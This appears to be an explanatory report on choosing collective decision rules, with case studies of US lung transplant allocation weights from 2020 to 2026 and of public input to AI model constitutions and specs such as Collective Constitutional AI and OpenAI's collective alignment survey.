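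People can also gain from this method by lying. If Ben says that the good is worth only 4 to him, the designer gives him 71% of it so that he and Ana appear to benefit equally. His true benefit rises from 4.44 to 5.71, and he still gains after subtracting his discomfort at having more than Ana. Shirali and colleagues show that charging each person for the loss they cause others would make honesty everyone's best strategy. That could work for advertising space, but few people would accept it for hospital places.

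This is a theoretical study, and nobody has yet shown that people can state their α and β reliably. The designer still chooses which objectives people can pick from and adds up their values with equal weight. The method does let people say that they care about others' results, which a ranking of their own options leaves out. It wouldn't help the parent who wants the local school to improve, because it only divides what already exists.

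### Searching for a rule that people will vote for

Researchers can search for a rule that people like instead of choosing one by its mathematical properties. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) trained a system to do this for a four-player investment game. One player received 10 coins in each round, and the others often received fewer. Each player chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution scheme paid it out.

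The researchers compared the system's scheme with three simple ones. If the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poorer players each put in all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Scheme | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

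To train the system, Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and built simulated players that contributed and voted as those people did. The system then used reinforcement learning to find a scheme that would win the simulated players' votes. New groups of people tried this scheme and a rival one, then voted on which to use again. The system's scheme won a majority against each of the three alternatives. It most resembled the scheme based on fractions, but it gave very little back to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

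The experiment shows that a system trained to win votes can find a popular rule that the researchers hadn't written down. But the game had one rich player and up to three poorer ones, so a scheme could win by favouring the poorer players. A majority vote doesn't protect the people who lose it, and a system trained to win votes will favour the majority at their expense when that wins votes. The players could also see the results of each scheme within minutes, which applicants and patients usually can't do.

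Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, take a more conventional approach to decisions that affect several groups. Their framework starts from an ordinary prediction model and compares several ways of turning its predictions into decisions, including compromises between the stakeholders' preferences. It scores each one on performance, fairness and goals specific to the case, and recommends the one with the best combined score. They tested it in two case studies of high-stakes decisions. An organisation could add the framework to a model it already has, which makes it more practical than designing a new objective. However, users choose how much each measure counts in the final score, so the disagreement about weights remains, and the result depends on which users get to choose.

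### Agreeing on the rule first

The right rule depends partly on the kind of question. Bachmann and colleagues match decisions in machine learning to different problems in social choice. Pooling judgements about a fact, such as whether a photograph shows a tumour, needs a rule that cancels out errors. Dividing a fixed total between several goals is a different problem, and so is choosing a set of options that together represent everyone. A group that uses one rule for all of these will probably handle some of them badly.

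The rule, like the people who decide, should be chosen before anyone sees the answers. The organiser could run several rules on invented answers and show the group where the results differ. In the example with five raters, the Borda rule picks the answer nobody ranks last, while the Copeland rule picks the one that three raters rank first and the other two rank last. People can sensibly argue about which of those they want, even if they have never heard of either rule.

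## A full case: setting the weights for lung transplants in the United States

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer scores the patients on the national waiting list, and the highest-scoring patient's hospital gets the first offer. The score is a weighted sum, much like the rules that some participants wrote for the Pittsburgh food charity. Its designers surveyed patients, professionals and the public, then used machine learning and multi-objective optimisation to choose the weights, although the score is not a machine learning system. This is one of the few cases where anyone can follow an objective from a survey to national use, and then see officials override the experts who designed it.

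The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the allocation rules. It has a board of directors and a committee of volunteer clinicians and patients for each type of organ. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. Local procurement organisations collect the organs and are supposed to offer them in the order of the list.

### The weights implicit in the old rule

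The previous rule sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. A few miles could therefore count for more than a large difference in need. In December 2018, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* recounts, OPTN's board approved a plan to replace these classes with one score for each patient. Work on lungs began in 2019, and the lung committee settled on six factors:

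- Urgency: how poor the patient's chances are over the next year without a transplant
- Survival: how long the patient should live after a transplant
- Biology: how few donors would suit the patient's blood group, antibodies and height
- Childhood: whether the patient is under 18
- Past donation: whether the patient once gave an organ as a living donor
- Efficiency: how close the patient's hospital is to the donor's

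Each factor has a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 100.

Before asking anyone for new weights, OPTN hired a research firm, RTI International, to estimate which weights would best reproduce the old rule's rankings. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports an estimated weight of 81% for distance. That weight covers the full range from a patient at the donor's hospital to one 4,415 nautical miles away, and Alcorn notes that people might not consider sending lungs that far. Over more realistic distances the weight was "far less than 81%", though still larger than any other. If the points fell evenly with distance, for example, the weight would be about 33% over a range of 500 miles. The old rule did favour nearby patients heavily, but the 81% figure depends a lot on the range the analysts chose.

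### The 2020 survey

In the summer of 2020, OPTN invited people to weight the factors through the analytic hierarchy process, in which they rated each pair from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). OPTN put the exercise on its website and presented it at 11 regional meetings, and 196 people responded. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients or their relatives. Most of this second group were transplant recipients or recipients' family members, so few respondents can have been waiting for lungs themselves.

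Respondents who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, or about half a minute for each of the 16 comparisons, which is very little time for questions this hard. One respondent chose the most extreme rating in favour of urgency over survival but wrote that they did not "exactly understand" the other option. Another rejected the question, arguing that what matters is how much longer a patient lives with a transplant than without one.

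Alcorn gave six groups equal weight when reporting the results, so that hospital staff wouldn't dominate. The four smallest groups therefore had two-thirds of the total weight, though they had about 49 respondents between them. On average, each of those respondents had seven times the influence of a hospital professional and five times that of a patient.

| Factor | Old rule (estimate) | Committee, 2020 | Survey, 2020 | Adopted, 2023 |
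|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Biology | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| Childhood | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Past donation | none | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Alcorn's table gives the committee's weight for biology as 10%, which we have corrected to 19%. This brings the column's total from 91% to 100% and fits Alcorn's statement that the committee gave 54% of the weight to factors concerned with equity. The survey column adds up to 98%, probably because of rounding.

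Some groups differed sharply from one another, which the averages don't show. Staff of procurement organisations ranked past donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Only hospital professionals put urgency first. The old formula for medical priority gave urgency twice the weight of survival, and every group wanted survival to have a larger share. The general public nearly reversed the ratio, giving urgency 36% and survival 64%. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the old formula, giving urgency 56% and survival 44%.

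Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that members should read the comments alongside the ratings. The exercise was consultation, since the committee was not bound by the answers.

### From target outcomes to weights

Committees had usually designed rules by picking some weights, asking for a simulation, looking at the results and trying again. Each round was slow. For example, the lung committee requested a set of simulations on 3 December 2020 and received the analysis, *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant* (Wey, Miller and colleagues, 2021), ten weeks later.

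*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the contractor that ran OPTN reversed the process. People first discuss the outcomes they want, and a computer then looks for weights that would produce them. The team started from an official simulator that replays patients and donors from 2009 to 2011 under any set of weights. The simulator was too slow for a broad search, so they combined it with machine learning and an optimiser, and built an interactive dashboard for the result. A user enters targets and gets six weights within seconds. If no weights can meet every target, the dashboard returns those that miss by the least overall, in relative terms.

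In one example, the user asks for as few deaths as possible, with a median travel distance for the lungs of at most 200 nautical miles and a transplant rate for children under 12 at least as high as under the old rule. The dashboard's weights meet both limits and reduce simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

To choose the weight for efficiency, the team plotted deaths on the waiting list against the distance that lungs travel. The old rule was well off the Pareto front, since other weights gave over 100 fewer deaths a year with the same median distance. The committee chose a weight of 10%, which was about where the curve bent. With lower weights, lungs travelled further and hardly any more patients survived, while higher weights shortened journeys but deaths rose quickly.

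The bend in the curve makes the choice easier, because people with quite different values might all choose a point near it, but it doesn't determine how many miles a life is worth. The analysis also supported the weight for efficiency that people had already reached, which was 9% in the committee and 10% in the survey. That looks partly like luck, because respondents who rated the importance of distance in half a minute couldn't have known where the bend was.

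The team also used 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights to examine the effect on blood groups. Group O patients can safely receive lungs only from group O donors, but those lungs can also go to patients in other groups. Giving biology more weight helped group O patients but disadvantaged everyone else, and giving it too much weight widened the gaps between groups. Partly for this reason, the committee kept the weight for blood group at 5%, as part of a total of 15% for biology. OPTN's board unanimously approved the new rule in December 2021, according to OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*, and it took effect on 9 March 2023.

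### What the survey changed

The adopted weights are somewhat closer to the survey's weights than to those from the committee's own answers in 2020. Matching the adopted weights would require moving about 12 percentage points between factors in the survey's weights and 16 in the committee's.

Most of that difference comes from survival. The committee had weighted urgency almost three times as heavily as survival, survey respondents weighted them about equally, and the final rule weights them exactly equally. Some respondents also complained that one year was too short a period for judging survival, and the adopted score uses five years. These two changes are the most likely signs of public influence, but the committee may have had other reasons for both. Respondents mostly agreed with the committee's existing views on giving high priority to children and low priority to distance.

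The experts kept control of nearly everything else. They chose the six factors, the scales and the outcomes that the dashboard could target. They also cut the weight for past donation to 5%, less than half the survey's figure. The cut seems to have done no harm. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* reports that fewer than ten past donors joined the list under the new rule and that all of them received transplants. Survey respondents can easily give a deserving group a large weight without knowing that the group is tiny or that a small weight would be enough.

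*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic criticism of the survey, arguing that it confused means with ends. Weights are only a way to get results, on this view, and a computer should work out which weights give which results. This seems right, and OPTN could have done better, since the committee could compare deaths with miles on a dashboard while the public answered questions about abstract factors.

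### Results against the simulations

OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* compares the first year of the new rule with the year before it.

| Per 100 patient-years on the waiting list | Year before | First year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 281 | 327 | +16% |
| Deaths, or removals because the patient was too sick | 24 | 17 | −29% |

Waiting-list deaths fell by more than the roughly 20% that simulations had projected. The rule can't be credited with all of this fall, because the supply of donors has also grown significantly in recent years, according to annual data from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR). More donors would reduce deaths under almost any rule, and a simple comparison of two years can't separate the two effects. Still, deaths did fall, as the designers predicted, and survival six months after a transplant stayed the same.

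Women also seem to have gained. They are shorter on average, which makes it harder to find lungs that fit them. Research covered in HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men* followed 6,878 adult candidates. Adjusted for other differences, women's transplant rate rose from 68% of men's in the year before the change to 84% in the year after.

The new rule worked less well for patients with blood group O. Within months, OPTN had to change how the rule treated blood type (in September 2023, according to a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*). Blood group still had a weight of 5% in 2025, so the change was presumably to the scale that converts blood groups into points. Transplant rates for group O rose afterwards, but in May 2025 OPTN (2025) reported that about 14.5% of lungs from group O donors were still going to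 patients in other groups. That October, the committee was again looking for ways to help group O patients.

The designers had studied blood groups specifically but still had to make a correction within the first year. Their simulator used data on patients and donors from more than a decade earlier, and they chose a low weight partly to avoid the opposite error. This error is a good reason to plan for early revision of any weights, even carefully chosen ones.

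### How hospitals and procurement organisations affect the score

A simulation of past patients can't show how hospitals will react to a new rule. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a 2018 heart transplant rule that gave high priority to patients with a certain type of balloon pump. The share of patients on the pump while they waited rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The pump can cause complications, so some patients may have faced extra risk to move up the list. Doctors might reply that the official categories miss things an experienced clinician can see, and that choosing a device that raises a patient's priority sometimes corrects the rule's mistakes.

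The lung score should be less vulnerable to this. It has no sharp boundary where one treatment moves a patient into a higher class, so a small change in a patient's record changes the points only slightly. But hospitals still supply the data and choose the treatments. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, suggests in a public comment that the score gives hospitals a reason to keep patients on the list until they are extremely ill. He points to an apparent rise in the share of patients who are in hospital when they get their transplant. That could be gaming, but a rule that gives priority to sicker patients should also produce such a rise. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying on measurements that hospitals can't easily influence and checking a random sample of cases.

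Hospitals can also turn down an offer of lungs, and no choice of weights can help a patient whose hospital keeps doing so. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, lists patients at cautious hospitals among those still at a disadvantage under the new rule.

Anagnostides and colleagues point out that hospital staff may answer the survey in their employer's interest, since a small rural hospital gains when organs travel further and a large city hospital gains when they don't. Counting the six groups equally limited this risk by reducing hospital professionals' share of the total from 44% to a sixth.

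The procurement organisations' behaviour mattered most, however. They sometimes bypass the ranking by patients' scores and offer an organ directly to a hospital further down the list, which officials call allocation out of sequence. This can save an organ that would otherwise go to waste while dozens of hospitals consider it. It is also less work, and it can favour hospitals that have a good relationship with the organisation. The practice was once rare, but by 2023 about 19% of organs of all types were allocated out of sequence.

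### The kidney redesign and the federal pause

Meanwhile, OPTN was extending the method to other organs. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) rewrote the kidney simulator so that it could simulate a year of allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. They ran 50,000 simulations, put the results on an interactive website for the kidney committee, and selected four optimised sets of rules that balanced the goals differently. If each simulation covered one year, the full set would take about nine days of computer time, compared with about 34 years on the old simulator.

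The rules did not go into use. In 2025 HRSA ordered OPTN to stop developing new rules of this kind. In September, Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, told the board that the reasons were mainly practical. OPTN had little money and more urgent problems, including donor safety and organs allocated out of sequence. To resume, OPTN would need a plan to deal with out-of-sequence lungs and another for monitoring the next organ whose rules would change. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) instead attributes the pause to the agency's investigation into out-of-sequence allocation. In both accounts, a shortage of computing power was no longer holding the redesign back.

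### The emergency change of 2026

In October 2025, HRSA told OPTN that out-of-sequence allocation had risen with the introduction of the new lung rule. It said compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the rule had changed allocation most, and had held steady in the West, where allocation had changed little. This is apparently because the new rule puts patients from many distant hospitals near the top of each list, and procurement organisations are tempted to depart from the list's order. OPTN's board asked the lung committee to propose a change by 20 November.

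The committee didn't want to change the score. It suggested running more simulations, developing a strategy covering all organs, and making some earlier improvements that had stalled, though OPTN (2025) also lists a short trial of extra points for efficiency among the committee's options. On 17 November, all 12 members who voted chose to leave the score alone and monitor the trend, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). When asked which change they would pick if the board insisted on one, nine chose to raise the weight for efficiency to 15% and use a steeper scale for distance, and three abstained.

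In simulations of that option, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places on a list fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Children and short patients fared slightly worse. One member doubted that the change would address the real cause of the delays. A hospital gets an hour to answer the first notice and then half an hour for each patient, so working through 20 patients can take 11 hours wherever they live.

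HRSA's representatives answered that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list and that allocation should be orderly rather than arbitrary. They added that OPTN now faced legal liability, which diverted money from patients. On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency change and adopted the committee's fallback option. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026.

| Factor | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
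|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25% | 23.61% |
| Survival | 25% | 23.61% |
| Biology | 15% | 14.17% |
| Childhood | 20% | 18.89% |
| Past donation | 5% | 4.72% |
| Efficiency | 10% | 15% |

Every weight except efficiency shrank by the same proportion, to 85/90 of its former value. The effect is larger than the five-point shift may suggest. Two patients might differ only in distance and urgency, with the nearer one getting full points for efficiency and the farther one getting none. Under the 2023 weights, the farther patient needed a lead of 0.40 on the urgency scale to come first (10/25). That patient now needs a lead of 0.64 (15/23.61).

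In a letter with 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the committee's unanimous recommendations "appear to have been overridden" and that patients had no chance to comment. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington asked OPTN to suspend the change. They have particular cause for concern because a study covered by RT Magazine found that patients in the West have fewer available donors than those in parts of the Midwest and South. Sinha also opposed the change at first, but then decided that it might discourage hospitals from waiting until patients were desperately ill.

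Two of the patient groups' claims are weaker than the rest. They wrote that the modelling shows the change will increase deaths, but at the 15% weight the simulated increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Their claim that the board ignored the committee is only partly true, because the board rejected the committee's first choice but followed its second.

The objection to the emergency procedure is harder to answer. By November 2025 the rate of out-of-sequence lungs had already fallen close to its level before the 2023 rule, according to the board's own minutes (OPTN, 2025). Across all organs, Anagnostides and colleagues report a fall from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal scrutiny began and before the new lung weights applied. The lung rule may have made the problem worse in some regions, but it can't explain why the out-of-sequence rate for kidneys rose from 2% in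 2020 to 18% in 2023. Kidneys had no continuous score like the one for lungs. In March 2021, however, OPTN replaced local boundaries for kidneys with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital, so wider sharing may have played a part for both organs. Anagnostides and colleagues blame closer federal monitoring, since 2021, of how many organs each organisation wastes.

Despite the emergency, there was enough time to ask people. More than five months passed between the vote and the new weights taking effect, and at the same meeting the board planned a 30-day public comment period for a different policy. According to HRSA (2026), the public could comment on the lung score change only after it took effect, until 3 July 2026. Shortly before that deadline, nearly 350 people had sent comments through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website, more than had answered the original survey.

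The people who took the 2020 survey advised a committee that could only advise the board, and the board was under pressure from the agency that oversees it. This arrangement did not require anyone to consult the respondents again before raising a weight that nearly every group had ranked near the bottom.

Judging the change will also be difficult. HRSA expected useful data on compliance within about two months. But staff from the national registry warned the committee that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to reveal a small effect quickly, and that patients who wait longer may survive to their transplant in much worse condition, which a count of deaths would miss. OPTN (2026) records that a board member asked on 5 June 2026 for figures on out-of-sequence allocation by organ, to help evaluate the lung change, and that officials were still building the tool. The emergency weights lapse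 after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces them. The resolution doesn't say what results would end them sooner, such as a rise in deaths or a fall in transplants for group O.

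## Public input to the rules that train language models

The lung score has six weights that anyone can look up. No formula that short controls a language model, but some developers train their models partly on principles in ordinary language, which people can write or vote on without using mathematics. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained an experimental model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries and changed some of its rules as a result.

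### How a written principle becomes a reward

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which takes its name from the list of principles, or constitution. It works roughly as follows.

1. The developer collects prompts, including some meant to draw out harmful answers.
2. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in the light of a principle and revises it, as Fortune (2026) describes. The developer trains the model on the revised answers.
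3. The model writes two answers to the same prompt. A judge model picks one by following an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
4. The developer trains the model on the judge's choices as if they were human ratings.

For example, if the judge prefers one answer to another with a probability of 80%, the Bradley–Terry model sets its reward 1.39 points higher.

Anthropic now uses its constitution more widely. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses it to rank responses and to produce synthetic training data. Claude models generate some of this data by simulating chats in which the guidelines apply (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

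The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the choices of thousands of paid raters. That is an advantage, but a principle can lose much of its influence between the public vote and the finished model.

| Stage | What the public could decide | How their wishes can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the principles | What the list contains | Organisers drop, merge or reword statements |
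| Choosing prompts | Which situations training covers | A principle about disabled users does little if few prompts concern them |
| Judging | Which answer fits a principle better | The judge may take "respectful" to mean formal |
| Combining with other training | How much the principles count | Rewards for other goals may outweigh them |
| Testing | What counts as success | Standard tests may not measure what people asked for |

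### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe training a language model on principles gathered from the public, which they believe had not been done before. Anthropic collaborated on the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology.

The sample of 1,002 American adults matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company didn't track. Recruitment excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is understandable, but it excluded many of the people who may be affected by such systems without ever using one.

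Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one, which cut down on repetition and nonsense. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. Most of their criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates and hateful remarks. But they also dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. Whoever proposed it was probably expressing a view about what the system should be for, which the format didn't allow participants to contribute.

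To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorts participants into groups that vote alike, which in this case produced two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. A statement's score is

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

and the cut-off was 0.723. Three invented statements show how this differs from a simple vote, if the larger group contains 65% of participants.

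| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall support | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |
| 70% | 98% | 80% | 0.69 | No |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the smaller group could block a principle that most participants liked. But it couldn't get its own favourites adopted without strong support from the larger group. The scoring rule also protects only groups large and distinctive enough for the software to find. If 3% of each group objects to a principle because it would harm them, and everyone else agrees with it, the principle still scores 0.94.

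The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two lists were similar. Two people independently split the public's statements into ideas, and three people independently merged similar ones, settling differences by consensus. The researchers then rewrote each resulting statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became the principle about respect quoted above.

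"Collective Constitutional AI" merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't count for more because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. Treating ideas equally is sensible, but it discards information about how much support each one had, since a principle that scored well above the cut-off counted no more than one that barely passed.

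The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid. Participants also agreed more than one might expect. On a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25.

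### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and raters found them about equally helpful. When raters compared them on harm, the models' scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model raters considered safer, because the paper uses the label "harmfulness" for the score in its table and "harmlessness" in its text.

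The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility. This is probably the best evidence that the public's wording had an effect. But only one model was trained on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

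The models also handled controversial questions differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model declined to answer more often, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. This is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their opinions.

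These results show that the principles changed the model in roughly the right direction, but not that the model followed them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it did, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so the public had no say in which should take priority.

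### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI first funded outside experiments. Silicon Republic reported in January 2024 that the company had awarded ten grants for "democratic inputs to AI" and planned a team to build on them. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes one early trial, in which 500 Americans answered questions about divisive cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a user who wants advice about abortion. The values behind their answers were arranged in a "moral graph" meant to identify the wisest ones.

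OpenAI's own largest published exercise followed in August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of just over 1,000 people with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, and about a third lived in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

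Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking, without reading the Spec. A model wrote three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best response, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

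People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model that applied the Spec had already learned from data about human preferences. It might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without it.

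The researchers used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example, that people would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The second method wouldn't work with a million participants, though, because a researcher couldn't read all their answers.

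OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report the same main results.

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
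| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | It could help someone target individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already favoured it but wanted more research and safeguards |

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution. It points out that participants judged each answer in isolation and didn't have to weigh erotica against children's safety, or a persuasive leaflet against the risk of mass manipulation. A panel that heard evidence on these risks might have reached the same conclusions as the company, but participants weren't given that evidence. OpenAI also didn't show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

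Less than two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults after all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that the company's chief executive defended the decision against criticism. The survey's participants had supported this change, but OpenAI had supported it before surveying them, so the episode doesn't show that the participants had any influence.

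### Disagreement that an average conceals

In January 2026 OpenAI released more of these participants' responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer. Participants rated the criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own.

Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps such conflicts, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

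The full version also favours some criteria over others when it scores an answer. Each criterion that the answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Participants never saw each other's additions, so only the person who added a criterion rated it. The organisers' prepared criteria could therefore easily outweigh those that participants added.

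To test the scores, the researchers showed new answers to 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The scores ordered pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. They predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The short version did about as well as the full one. A few rules can apparently capture the average view fairly well but predict individual preferences poorly.

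The dataset is less informative about differences between countries. On average, about 17 people contributed to each prompt. If a third of them lived in the United States, as in the survey overall, about 11 came from the other 18 countries, or fewer than one per country. Researchers could combine prompts on the same theme, but the dataset has too few people per prompt to set a Kenyan or a Japanese default for a particular question.

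Companies can reach more people. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many said they wanted more time for life outside work. That may help a company decide what to build, but it doesn't establish which of two answers a judge model should prefer.

### Who writes the rules in late 2026

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it has reorganised the document around underlying values, such as faithfulness to human intent, because its models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a familiar division of authority: OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers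 direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the Spec. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Public feedback is one input, along with internal testing, policy changes and new products. The company also released tests that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, which begins to fill the gap that Huang and colleagues left.

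In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models with contributions. The version on Anthropic's website calls the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, though it covers only the main, general-access models. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the explanations as a way to help the model act well, and a spokesperson told Fortune that models need to apply broad principles in new situations instead of mechanically following rules.

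This may well produce better behaviour, but it makes the method of 2023 harder to repeat, because people can vote on 275 separate statements more easily than on a long argument whose parts depend on each other. Anthropic also wrote the document mainly for Claude to read. Yuval Shany argues, in an article presented in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that if the company thinks the text is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version suited to them. Anthropic could also ask people about specific cases, as OpenAI did, and check the document against their answers.

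No public process appears to bind either company. Lawfare leaves open whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will ever have real authority to amend it. The *California Law Review* article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* is harsher, arguing that the constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic and that its thoroughness makes questions the public should still be debating look settled. The first point is clearly right. The second is less certain, because critics can quote and attack a published rule, which they couldn't do when companies kept their instructions to raters private.

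Other developers have begun to publish similar documents. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing them and notes that little independent guidance exists. For now, each company decides how much public input to seek.

### One set of rules or many

The main argument for one shared set of rules is that a chatbot's answers affect people other than the user. If someone asks for help with making a bomb or manipulating voters, the answer could harm people who aren't part of the conversation. With shared rules, everyone also knows what to expect, and critics can examine a single text. But the CoVal results suggest that any single set will disappoint many people on contested questions, and OpenAI doubts that one set of behaviours will ever suit everyone.

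The companies usually respond by offering personal settings. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) presents ChatGPT as something people can adapt. Under the Model Spec, users can change defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything different, but they can't override hard rules, such as those against contributing to physical harm. The model may infer a preferred tone from context, but it should depart from a default such as objectivity only if the user explicitly asks.

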